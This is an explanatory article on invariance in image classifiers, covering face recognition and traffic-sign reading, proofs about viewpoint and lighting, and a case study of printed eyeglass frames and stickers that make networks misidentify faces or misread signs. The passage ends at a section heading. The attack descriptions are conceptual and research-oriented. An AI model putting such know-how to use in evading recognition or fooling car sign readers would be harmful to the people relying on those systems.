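# Invariance in vision classifiers, and the glasses and stickers that defeat face and street-sign recognition

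## What does it mean for a vision classifier to be invariant?

A vision classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a handwritten digit as a 7, a road sign as a stop sign, or a face as that of a particular employee. Many things about an image can vary while the right category stays the same. The camera can move a little to the left, the sun can go behind a cloud, or the employee can put on glasses. A classifier is invariant to such a change if its output stays the same.

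Engineers want classifiers to be invariant because no two photographs of the same sign match pixel for pixel. Invariance also matters for security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two well-known cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Printed eyeglass frames made face recognition systems miss or misidentify the wearer, and black and white stickers made a classifier misread road signs. A person would have had no trouble recognizing the same faces and signs.

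### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A classifier is a function *f* that turns this list into a much shorter one, with one score for each class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, write it as a map from *d* pixel values to *C* class scores. The softmax formula converts these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The class with the highest probability is the answer. Suppose a sign classifier with three classes returns 2 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is "stop".

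In a neural network, *f* is a long chain of simple operations containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, the weights (θ for short). Training sets their values. The developer needs a collection of images with correct labels and a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. For the stop sign above it comes to 0.41, and it would reach zero if the probability reached 1. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights one small step in the direction that lowers it:

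θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of those slopes, and α is the step size. The training program repeats this update many times over the whole collection. The procedure does not directly require invariance. If the finished network tolerates changes in lighting, it does so because the training images varied in lighting or the developer built the tolerance into the structure of *f*.

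### Invariance and equivariance

Let *x* be an image and *t* a transformation, for instance a shift of ten pixels to the right. The function *f* is invariant to *t* if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every image *x*. Often the interest is in a whole family of transformations. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, define invariance over a group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. The four quarter-turns of a square image form one. All the versions of an image that the group can produce make up its orbit, and an invariant function has a single value on the whole orbit. Photographs fit this algebra imperfectly. Nobody can fully undo a rotation by an arbitrary angle, as *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025)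 points out, because parts of the picture get lost on the way.

Equivariance is the related property that the output changes in step with the input:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x))

where *t′* is the matching transformation of the output. Take a photograph with a stop sign in it and shift the picture ten pixels to the right. A program that names the sign should return "stop" both times, which is invariance. A program that draws a box around the sign should draw the box ten pixels further to the right, which is equivariance. Invariance is then the special case in which *t′* does nothing.

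Convolution, the basic operation of most image networks of the past decade, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and records how strongly each spot matches those weights. It is equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting the picture shifts the output in the same way (*Dependence of Microstructure Classification Accuracy on Crystallographic Data Representation*, 2025). That alone does not make the final answer invariant, because in many networks the last layers attach separate weights to each position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the remaining sensitivity to position to those layers.

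"The same output" can mean the same answer, the same probabilities or the same scores. Suppose a shadow falls on the stop sign and its score drops from 2 to 1.2 while the other two scores stay the same. The probability of "stop" falls from 0.67 to 0.47, but "stop" is still the answer, so the classifier's answer is invariant to the shadow but its scores are not. Equal scores are the strictest requirement. As Moskalev and colleagues note, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so equal probabilities do not imply equal scores. For a car or a door lock, only the final answer matters, but the scores still matter to an attacker because they show how close the answer is to changing.

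### When the label and the answer come apart

All of this concerns only the model, but whether an invariance is good depends on a second function, which gives the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues call this function the oracle. In practice, it is a person or a panel of people looking at the picture. A change that keeps the oracle's label is label-preserving (their word is "nuisance"), and one that alters it is "semantic". A perfect classifier would keep its answer under every label-preserving change and switch to the new label under every semantic one. Real classifiers fall short of this in two ways. The table assumes that the model classified the original image correctly.

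| | The model's answer stays | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct label stays** | Correct: useful invariance | Error of sensitivity |
| **The correct label changes** | Error of excessive invariance | Correct, if the new answer is the new label |

A one-pixel shift can cause an error of sensitivity. No person would relabel a photograph because it had moved by one pixel, but Alabau-Bosque and colleagues write that in extreme cases such a shift completely changes a standard network's answer.

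*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates excessive invariance with a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Changing 20 of its pixels makes people read it as a 5, but excessively invariant models still classify it as a 3.

The two terms describe a pair of images, a starting point and an end point. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same misread image can therefore be either kind of error, depending on the starting point. The altered digit, a 5 that the model reads as a 3, is an error of excessive invariance when compared with the original 3, but an error of sensitivity when compared with another 5 that the model reads correctly.

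Whether a transformation is harmless also depends on which classes the classifier must tell apart. Moskalev and colleagues dropped the digit 9 from their rotation experiments because it is easy to confuse with a 6. A classifier perfectly invariant to half-turns would have to give the same label to an upright 6 and to that figure turned upside down, which looks like a 9, so it would get one of the two wrong.

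### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model errs while the correct answer stays the same. The resulting error is one of sensitivity, though some researchers use the term more broadly for any input built to cause an error, including one that exploits excessive invariance. According to NIST, the idea dates back to 2004 in spam filtering, and in 2013 two groups independently discovered that gradient methods are effective at finding such inputs for neural networks and other models.

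*Disrupting Machine Learning* (Evtimov, 2021) gives the standard formulation of an adversarial attack. The attacker starts with an image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for an image *x′* close to *x* that the model misclassifies. The attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the result must be a particular class the attacker has chosen. As in training, the search commonly follows a gradient, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

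"Close to *x*" needs a measure, and the usual one is an lp norm. If Δ is the list of changes to the pixels, its lp norm is

‖Δ‖ₚ = (Σ |Δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With *p* = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. Letting *p* grow without limit gives l∞, the largest change to any one pixel. The l0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels have changed. An attack or a defence has a budget ε, and only changes with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues spell out the assumption behind the budget, that every change within it leaves the correct label the same. Distance in pixel space is a crude guide to whether the correct label changes. In one of their illustrations, an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same l2 size leaves the goldfinch in place.

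A sticker or a patterned eyeglass frame exceeds a small limit of this sort. Consider a greyscale face image of 112 by 112 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Faint noise that changes every pixel by 0.01 has an l∞ size of 0.01 and an l2 size of 1.12. A patch that covers one twentieth of the image and changes each pixel there by 0.5 has an l∞ size of 0.5, fifty times that of the noise, and an l2 size of about 12.5. The patch is the smaller change only by the l0 count, with 627 pixels against 12,544. A proof that no change of l∞ size up to 0.01 can alter the classifier's answer therefore does not apply to the patch. The attacker instead limits where the pattern goes. It can be as bright as a printer allows, provided that people still recognise the face or the sign and do not find the pattern suspicious. Evtimov and his co-workers shaped some of their patterns to look like graffiti.

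The terminology is unsettled. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) use "adversarial perturbation" only for noise that people cannot see, and classify eyeglasses, along with masks and replayed videos, as "spoof attacks". NIST classifies printed eyeglass frames as "physically realizable" adversarial attacks.

### What the attacker knows

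In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few outsiders know this much. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and has two main options. One is to send the model many images and use the scores or labels it returns to guide the search. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a different model, called the surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the target. This often works, and NIST cites evidence that separately trained models have partly overlapping boundaries between classes. Success depends on how vulnerable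 the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) treat transfer as the most realistic threat to cars, since manufacturers keep their sign-reading software closed. A white-box success rate measures how badly a model can fail when the attacker has full access to it, so the danger from someone without that access needs a separate test.

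### How face recognition works

Deployed systems combine the neural network with several other steps, and an attack has to work despite all of them. Face recognition starts with a detector, which finds the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. Alignment removes some of the variation in advance, so the network has less to be invariant to. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of the well-known model FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%.

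Next, a network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the face a position in an abstract space. *FaceNet* (2015) introduced a version with 128 numbers. It trained the network on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, adjusting the weights until the matching pair lay closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. The distance between two embeddings then indicates how different the faces are. Because the network outputs a position rather than a name from a fixed list, the system can handle people who never appeared in the training data.

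da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critique of the technology, gives the sizes for a contemporary system. A surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values yields five landmarks and an aligned face of 12,544 pixels. The network reduces that face to 512 numbers, and comparison with a stored face reduces those to one similarity score, from which the system makes one decision.

The decision is either identification or verification. In identification, the system works out who a person is by comparing the embedding with a gallery of stored ones and returning the nearest. In verification, it decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone, using a match threshold that the operator fixes beforehand. *CipherFace* (2025) explains that the system declares a match if the distance between the two embeddings is below this threshold. The embedding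 therefore does not need to be perfectly invariant, and it never is. New glasses or a dim room will move the embedding somewhat, but the decision holds as long as the distance stays on the correct side of the threshold.

Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches, in which the system mistakes two people for one, but increases false non-matches, in which it fails to connect two pictures of the same person. In NIST's (2019) test of commercial face recognition software, the false match rate goes to zero and the false non-match rate goes to one as the threshold rises. An intruder trying to unlock someone else's phone needs a false match, while someone hiding from a watch-list camera needs a false non-match.

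### How cars read signs

A car's traffic sign recognition system detects and reads road signs in camera images. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windshield cameras for it. Here too, a detector must first find signs of any size anywhere in the frame, and a classifier then identifies each one. Some detectors, of which the YOLO family is the best known, do both jobs in a single pass. Two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify their contents. Either way, when a sign moves across the image, the box around it should move with it and its predicted label should stay the same.

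Much of the early research on stickers tested attacks on the classifier alone, using images already cropped to the sign. According to NIST, a complete detector is harder to fool because it examines many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the attacker has to succeed in all the relevant ones.

A car's camera also captures the same sign in many frames as the car approaches. Tracking software links these detections and typically keeps a sign in memory for less than three seconds after last detecting it, so a misreading in one frame may not affect what the driver sees on the dashboard. The commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested commonly kept a detected sign in memory longer, until the car had driven past it.

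## Which changes of viewpoint, lighting and rotation should leave the label unchanged?

While a car approaches a road sign, its camera sees the sign from a changing angle, a cloud may cross the sun, and the post may lean. The sign remains the same, so the car should read it the same way throughout. This tolerance can't extend to every change of viewpoint, lighting and rotation. Some rotations turn one sign into another, and for viewpoint and lighting there are proofs that no useful function of a single image can ignore every change for every object.

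### What each change does to the pixels

*Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2017) describes the set of all possible inputs as the product of a smaller set of base images and a set of allowed transformations. Applying every transformation to every base image produces the full set, and the paper assumes that each transformed copy keeps its base image's label.

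In-plane rotation, which turns the picture about the camera's line of sight, fits this scheme best. It mainly moves each brightness value to a new place, with some blurring and some loss at the corners.

A change of viewpoint also reveals and hides surfaces. When a head turns to the side, one ear comes into view and the far cheek disappears. The old image doesn't show that ear, so rearranging its pixels can't produce the new image. A road sign is easier because it is flat. From an angle it looks narrower, and its near edge looks taller than its far edge, but no part of it hides another, so software can largely reverse the distortion.

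A change of lighting leaves everything in place and alters the brightness. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, in *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, work mainly with matte surfaces, which look equally bright from every direction. The brightness *I* of a point on such a surface is

I = ρ (s · n)

Here ρ is the albedo, the share of light that the surface reflects, which depends on its paint or skin tone. The vector *n* has length 1 and points straight out of the surface, and *s* points towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. Doubling the lamp's strength doubles every pixel value, which is easy to correct. Moving the lamp is harder to correct, because *s* · *n* rises at some points and falls at others, depending on which way the surface faces. *I* is zero in shadow, where the surface faces away from the lamp or something blocks the light. *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*,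 by Zickler, Mallick and colleagues, points out that highlights on glossy surfaces create image features that match neither the shape nor the colour of the surface.

### Orbits, and the 6 that becomes a 9

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) uses the example of quarter-turns, which form a group. An image's orbit is the set of images that quarter-turns can produce from it. Because quarter-turns can be combined and undone freely, any two images have either the same orbit or orbits with no images in common. A fully invariant classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label.

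Shao and colleagues assume that the correct label is also constant on every orbit that contains a natural image. This is an assumption about the world. It is reasonable for cars, since an upside-down photograph of a car still shows a car, even if classifiers are rarely given one.

Rotation can change a digit's label. A half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half-turns can't distinguish them. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label after a half-turn, while a 4 is no longer a digit. Moskalev and colleagues left out the 9s, but an engineer who has to read real house numbers can't do that.

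Allowing only small tilts still forces a 6 and a 9 to share a label if the rule applies to every image. Suppose that a tilt of 30 degrees must never change the label. An upright 6 then keeps its label when tilted by 30 degrees. The tilted 6 is also an image, so the label must hold at 60 degrees too, and after six steps it must hold at 180, where the figure is a 9. The rule must instead allow tilts of up to 30 degrees *from upright*, so a classifier must treat an upright digit differently from one that is already tilted. The permitted tilts no longer form a group, because two of them can add up to one outside the range.

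Viewpoint changes of a solid object do not form a group acting on images, because each transformation in such a group must determine the new image from the old one alone. Moving the camera 30 degrees to the left does not do this, since two different objects can look the same from one direction. A cube seen corner-on has a hexagonal outline, and a suitably painted flat hexagonal plate would produce the same photograph, but photographs of the two would differ after the camera moved. Rotations in three-dimensional space do form a group, but they act on the objects, and a single photograph does not determine the object.

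### Four street signs

A square picture has eight symmetries: leaving it unchanged, three rotations, and mirroring it left to right, top to bottom or across either diagonal. The image-processing library Albumentations lists these for use on training images. A forward-facing camera does not normally capture a mirrored sign, but training software can easily create one.

The table below applies the seven actual changes to four signs of the common European type, working from their geometry:

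- No entry is a red disc with a white horizontal bar.
- Turn right is a blue disc with a straight arrow pointing right.
- Keep right is a blue disc with an arrow pointing down and to the right at 45 degrees.
- The speed limit is a 60 in a red ring.

The falling diagonal runs from top left to bottom right, and the rising diagonal from bottom left to top right.

| Sign | Label stays | Becomes another sign | No valid sign |
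|---|---|---|---|
| **No entry** | Half-turn; left-right mirror; top-bottom mirror | None | Both quarter-turns; both diagonal mirrors |
| **Turn right** | Top-bottom mirror | Turn left: half-turn or left-right mirror. Ahead only: anticlockwise quarter-turn or rising-diagonal mirror | Clockwise quarter-turn; falling-diagonal mirror |
| **Keep right** | Falling-diagonal mirror | Keep left: clockwise quarter-turn or left-right mirror | Half-turn; anticlockwise quarter-turn; top-bottom mirror; rising-diagonal mirror |
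| **Speed limit 60** | None | None | All seven |

No single change preserves the label for all four signs, or even for the three other than the speed limit. The same change can also affect two speed limits differently. After a top-bottom mirror, an 80 still reads as 80 because both of its digits look nearly the same upside down, but a 60 no longer reads as 60.

The changes in the middle column are the dangerous ones for a developer, because a classifier trained to ignore left-right mirroring would have to confuse turn right with turn left. *Traffic Sign Classifier*, a small programming project, mirrors training pictures to get more of them, but sets the label class by class. It keeps mirrored straight-ahead signs in their class and files mirrored turn-right signs under turn left. For changes in the last column, such as turning a 60 upside down, a classifier with a fixed list of signs has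 no correct answer. It would need an extra class for "not a sign", or a way to abstain.

### No measurement survives every change of view

Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, proved that no measurement of an image is unaffected by viewing angle for every object made of points in space, however many points there are. Such a measurement would have avoided the need to list the harmless changes sign by sign. The proof covers three camera models. In orthographic projection, parallel rays carry each point onto the image, so distance does not affect size. Weak perspective adds one scale factor for the whole object. True perspective makes the near parts of an object appear larger than the far parts.

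Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, credit Burns and colleagues with an independent proof of a similar result, and give a short argument of their own for orthographic projection with scaling. Let *f* be a function that has one value for all views of the same object. If two objects look identical from some direction, *f* has the same value on that shared image, and therefore on every view of both objects. Now take any two objects with three points each, *A* and *B*, and exchange their points one at a time:

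(a₁, a₂, a₃) → (b₁, a₂, a₃) → (b₁, b₂, a₃) → (b₁, b₂, b₃)

Each object in this chain differs from the next by a single point. When the first two are viewed along the straight line through a₁ and b₁, those points land on the same spot in the image. The objects have their other two points in common, so they share this view, and *f* has the same value for both. The same argument applies to the next two steps, so *f* has the same value for *A* and *B*. It also covers objects with different numbers of points, because a view along the line through two points of an object merges them into one. Every object is therefore linked to every other, and *f* is constant. As with the tilted 6, the harm comes from combining harmless steps.

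The proof relies on the rare viewing directions in which two points line up exactly, where a practical system could tolerate errors. Moses and Ullman find that *f* must still be constant even if it errs on up to about 14% of all viewing directions, provided that very similar objects have similar bad directions, so that together these stay under the limit. Letting the value of *f* vary slightly from view to view does not help either. If the ranges for different objects do not overlap, a threshold turns *f* back into an exact invariant, and the theorem applies.

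The theorem still allows functions that depend on which objects they have to tell apart. A classifier trained on a fixed list of signs is one such function, so it may be able to recognise those signs from most angles. Face recognition is harder, because the system must also handle strangers. Moses and Ullman show that even when the objects are restricted to those close to some prototype, as one might describe faces, every function that is view-invariant for the whole class is still constant.

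Symmetry does help. Suppose each point (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) of an object has a mirror partner (−xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ). After a rotation and a rescaling, the horizontal distance between the two partners in the image is 2·s·r·xᵢ, where *s* is now the scale and *r* depends only on the rotation. Dividing the distance for one pair by the distance for another cancels both:

dᵢ / d₁ = xᵢ / x₁

If the outer corners of someone's eyes are 90 mm apart and the corners of the mouth are 50 mm apart, the ratio is 1.8. When the head turns until the eyes appear only 60 mm apart, the mouth appears about 33 mm wide, and the ratio is still 1.8 as long as perspective is negligible and all four corners remain visible. Moses and Ullman also show that a function that is view-invariant for all symmetric objects can use only these ratios, so it could not distinguish two people with the same proportions. A smile would also cause errors,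 because it widens the mouth and changes the ratio.

A classifier can also use a property that holds from almost every viewpoint, rather than all of them. A straight edge looks straight from everywhere, while a bent wire lying in a plane looks straight only from within that plane. A straight line in a photograph is therefore good evidence of a straight edge, but the strength of that evidence depends on the camera's resolution. According to *What Is a 'Degenerate' View?*, misleading views have a non-negligible probability at finite resolution, and any viewpoint stops being typical if the resolution is low enough. This makes the evidence less reliable for a distant sign only a few pixels wide.

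### Any two photographs can show the same object

Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for lighting. They call an illumination invariant discriminative if it has different values on at least two images, and show that none exists for matte objects under distant lamps. This is because, for any two images, a single matte object could have produced both under two different lamps.

Call the images *I* and *J*, and the lamps *s* and *l*. The unknown object has to satisfy the brightness formula twice, at every pixel:

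I = ρ (s · n) and J = ρ (l · n)

Multiplying the first equation by l · n and the second by s · n makes the right-hand sides equal. The albedo then drops out, and what remains is

(I l − J s) · n = 0

Since *n* depends only on the slopes of the surface, this is an equation for the object's shape. Chen and colleagues prove that it has a smooth solution for every pair of positive, smooth images and nearly every pair of lamps, and that the solution can be chosen so that the surface casts no shadows on itself. Once the shape is known, either brightness formula gives the albedo.

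The calculation is simple when *J* has its lamp at the camera and *I* has its lamp directly to the right. The equation then gives the surface a left-to-right slope of −I/J. Where *I* is 0.3 and *J* is 0.6, the surface drops by half a pixel's width for each pixel to the right. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the height. If the two photographs show different people, the result is a painted relief that looks like one person under the side lamp and the other under the front lamp. A function unaffected by lighting must give both photographs the same value. Since *I* and *J* can be any two photographs, the function must give every photograph the same value.

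The proof rules out certainty for all possible objects, but such a relief is unlikely to turn up at a passport gate, and the proof shows little about how much lighting matters for ordinary faces. *Face Recognition* (Adini, Moses and Ullman, 1997) measured this by comparing, pixel by pixel, photographs of 25 men without glasses or beards, taken under tightly controlled conditions with the lamp on the left or on the right. Each man's picture lit from the left was closer to every other man's picture lit from the left than to his own picture lit from the right. Turning the camera by 34 degrees also made the comparison fail for all 25 men, while a smile caused no failures.

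Adini and her co-authors then tried 107 ways of preprocessing the images, such as extracting edges or filtering for stripes of a certain width and direction. The best still failed on 20% of the faces when the lamp moved from left to right, and on 8% when it moved only from left to centre. People who had learned the same faces identified more than 97% of new upright pictures. When all the pictures were upside down, they identified 89% under new lighting and 85% from new viewpoints. Simple filtering would work equally well either way up, so the researchers take the drop as a sign that people also use knowledge specific to faces.

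Chen and colleagues used a measurement that lighting usually doesn't change much: the direction of the image gradient, in which brightness rises fastest at a pixel. At a painted edge on a flat surface, this direction is the same wherever the lamp stands. On a curved surface of uniform colour it varies, but it most often lies along the direction of strongest curvature. They estimated how much it varies from 1,280 photographs of 20 objects under 64 flashes, and used those statistics to match 450 pictures of ten faces, with one stored picture per person. With the lamp 50 to 77 degrees off to the side, the method misidentified 1.4% of the pictures, while a plain comparison by correlation misidentified 65%. The test was small, with ten people in similar poses, but it shows that error rates on actual objects can be low even when a theorem about all conceivable objects holds.

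Narrowing the class of surfaces also helps achieve invariance to lighting. Zickler and colleagues use colour to construct functions that highlights do not affect, for materials whose reflection combines a matte part with a glossy one.

### Who decides what the correct label is?

Human judgement is the usual standard for the correct label, but not the only one. Moses and Ullman mention that people may take a cube for a flat hexagon from certain angles. If the label depends on what people see, the change of view has changed it to "hexagon", but if it depends on the object, it is still "cube" and the people made a mistake. The choice of standard affects the score of any classifier tested on that picture.

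In face recognition, the person's actual identity must determine the label, because the purpose is to establish who somebody is. A good disguise changes what onlookers see without changing who is wearing it. If human opinion set the label, misidentifying a disguised person would not count as an error when the disguise had fooled the onlookers too. Road signs are different because they exist for people to read, and a sign that every driver reads as "stop" works as a stop sign whatever its maker intended.

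Whether a rotation should change the label can also depend on the task. Suppose a bolt comes loose and a keep-right sign slips a quarter-turn clockwise. By the table above, drivers now see a keep-left sign, but the plate is still a keep-right sign and the road authority still wants traffic to pass on the right. A program that takes inventory of signs should record a damaged keep-right sign. A car should pass on the right if the road layout or a map reveals the mistake, and otherwise slow down. A classifier given only the cropped image will answer "keep left", and that answer will count as correct if people labelled the test set from the same crops.

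## Why do the invariances of face and street-sign recognition depend on the input?

The changes that a useful classifier ignores depend on the picture. It ignores glasses on a face and graffiti on a stop sign. Engineers rarely program these rules one by one. The network learns most of them from its training pictures, so if those pictures never included a change, the network may react to it even though every person ignores it.

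### Range and kind

Let T(x) be the set of changes that keep the correct label of an image *x*. Input-dependent invariance means

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every *t* in T(x)

where T(x) can differ from one image to the next.

Sometimes inputs differ in how much of a single transformation they tolerate, as a 6 and a 0 differ in how far they can turn. The same is true of cropping. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) cropped photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and ran six existing networks on the crops. On average, accuracy began to fall once less than about 30% of the picture remained, but for some classes 8% was enough, and for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. These limits were very similar across the six networks. People's limits may be different, but they must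 also vary between classes, because a small patch of stripes can identify a zebra, while a small patch of varnished wood could belong to a violin or a cello.

In other cases the difference is in the kind of change:

| Change | Handwritten digit | Face, if the label is the person's identity | Road sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half-turn** | An 8 stays an 8, a 6 becomes a 9 | Same person | Depends on the sign |
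| **A few dark strokes** | Can turn a 3 into an 8 | Same person | Usually the same sign |
| **Different colours** | Same digit | Same person | Can be a different sign |
| **Lower half hidden** | An 8 and a 9 look alike | Same person, but harder to recognise | A stop sign is still readable, a downward arrow may not be |

Which changes a classifier should ignore depends on which other classes are nearby. No amount of paint turns one person into another, but a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. The position of a stroke can matter too. Black paint across the rim of a 30 sign doesn't change its meaning, but the same paint on the open side of the 3 makes the sign read 80.

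### What a face recogniser learns to ignore

A person stays the same person with glasses, make-up, a new haircut, a smile, a surgical mask or twenty more years. Since the label depends on identity, the correct label stays the same however large these changes are. But some of them remove more evidence than others. A smile changes the shape of the mouth, while a mask hides the mouth and most of the nose. A system that can't match a heavily covered face should decline to answer rather than name someone else.

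Hair is a borderline case. People cut and dye it, but many keep the same style for years, so a network may make fewer mistakes if it gives hair some weight.

A different task on the same photographs can require the opposite invariances. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained networks to detect attributes such as a smile or a necklace. They expected a network trained to identify people to ignore features unrelated to identity, and their results fit this. With a separate network for each of 40 attributes, their average error was 9.2%, against 12.7% for an earlier system whose attribute network was first trained to identify people. The improvement was very large for some attributes unrelated to identity, such as earrings and necklaces. These results support the expectation only loosely, because the two systems also differed in design.

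Training creates these invariances through the loss. FaceNet's triplets are one example, and Evtimov also describes losses that compare photographs in pairs. In a common version, *d* is the distance between the two embeddings, *m* is a margin that the developer chooses, and the loss is

- d² if both photographs show the same person
- max(0, m − d)² if they show different people.

Two photographs of the same woman, with and without glasses, have zero loss only if their embeddings are identical, so training weakens any response to glasses that separates them. Photographs of two different women who both wear glasses have a positive loss if their embeddings are closer than *m*, so the network can't give everyone with glasses the same embedding without incurring a loss. Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the embedding depends on features that vary little between photographs of one person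 and a lot between people.

A network learns to ignore a change only if its training pictures contain that change. If nobody in the collection appears both with and without a mask, no pair of pictures trains the network to ignore masks. Collecting many photographs of each person makes such omissions less likely. Parkhi and his co-workers trained a well-known face network on about 1,000 photographs of each of 2,622 celebrities.

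Face alignment leaves glasses and smiles in the picture. It also puts glasses at almost the same pixels in every picture, which probably makes them an easy feature for a network to use.

### The only man with glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make face recognition networks misidentify the wearer. One network was trained to recognise ten people, five from their laboratory and five celebrities, using about 40 photographs of each. Three of the researchers tried to evade it by wearing frames that covered about 6% of the face image. The network misidentified two of them in 100% and 97% of their photographs, but it recognised the third every time. When he switched to larger frames that covered 10% of the image, it misidentified him in 80% of his photographs.

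He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs. Sharif and colleagues conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, so that wearing frames of any pattern also added evidence that the face was his.

The arithmetic of training shows how this could happen. Let *g* be 1 for a picture with glasses and 0 for one without, and suppose the network adds wₖ · g to the score of person *k*. With cross-entropy loss, the slope for this weight is

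∂L/∂wₖ = Σ (pₖ − yₖ), summed over the pictures with glasses

where pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to person *k*, and yₖ is 1 if the picture shows that person and 0 otherwise. Early in training, each of the ten people has a probability of about 0.1. If one man is the only wearer, every picture in the sum is his, and each contributes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 to his slope. Gradient descent therefore raises his weight. For each of the other nine people the same pictures contribute +0.1, so their weights fall. If all ten people wore glasses equally often, one picture in ten would contribute −0.9 to a given person's slope and the other nine would contribute +0.1 each. These cancel, and glasses would not become evidence for anyone.

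Sharif and colleagues kept the first 37 layers of Parkhi's network fixed and trained only a new final stage. For that stage to associate glasses with one man, the fixed layers must still have passed on some information about glasses. So even if the conjecture is right, training on a thousand photographs per celebrity only made those layers less sensitive to glasses, not fully invariant to them.

Two other results fit the conjecture. A second network could recognise 143 people, but it failed to recognise the same man in any of his photographs when he wore the smaller frames. Its training set included 140 celebrities, some of whom presumably wore glasses. On the ten-person network, a female colleague wore frames designed to make her pass as him, and they worked in 88% of her photographs. But both results have other possible explanations. A network with 143 people has many more possible wrong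 answers, and another researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich on the ten-person network just as often.

A simple test would be to put plain frames on the other nine people and see whether the network's probability for the glasses-wearer rises. A more thorough test would retrain the network twice, once with everybody wearing glasses in half of their photographs and once with somebody else as the only wearer. If the conjecture is right, the smaller frames should hide the original man in both cases, and the new wearer should be difficult to hide in the second.

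### What pictures of road signs leave out

Much of the research on road signs uses the datasets GTSRB, which has German signs, and LISA, which has American ones. Both contain pictures of real signs taken from cars on the road. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size, angle, sharpness and lighting vary between frames, so a classifier trained on those frames can learn to ignore such differences.

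The sign's condition stays the same throughout, so thirty frames of it give only one example of wear. Stickers and graffiti appear only on signs that had them when the car drove past, and the same sign rarely appears both with and without them. Training on these collections therefore exposes a classifier to much less variation in stickers than in distance.

Human drivers get plenty of practice with graffiti and stickers on signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe graffiti as commonplace vandalism that most people "expect and ignore". Drivers have to ignore it, along with stickers, dirt, faded paint and a dusting of snow, because they must still stop at a stop sign that has any of these on it. Eykholt and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two collections of sign pictures, LISA and GTSRB, and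 measured accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on their respective test pictures. Because the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, these scores are a poor guide to how well the classifiers handle stickers.

Developers can add some missing variation with data augmentation, which creates extra training pictures by transforming existing ones. This works only if the transformed picture has the right label, so mirroring suits a no-entry sign but not a turn-right sign. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of turn-right and turn-left pictures, mirrors a random half of each and leaves the labels unchanged. Half of the left-pointing arrows now have the label "turn right". A classifier trained on these pictures can do no better than guess between the two signs.

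Balestriero and colleagues prove a general version of this. If transforming some training pictures changes their correct labels but the training set keeps the old ones, a network that fits every training label perfectly has learned the wrong function.

### Augmentation that harms some classes

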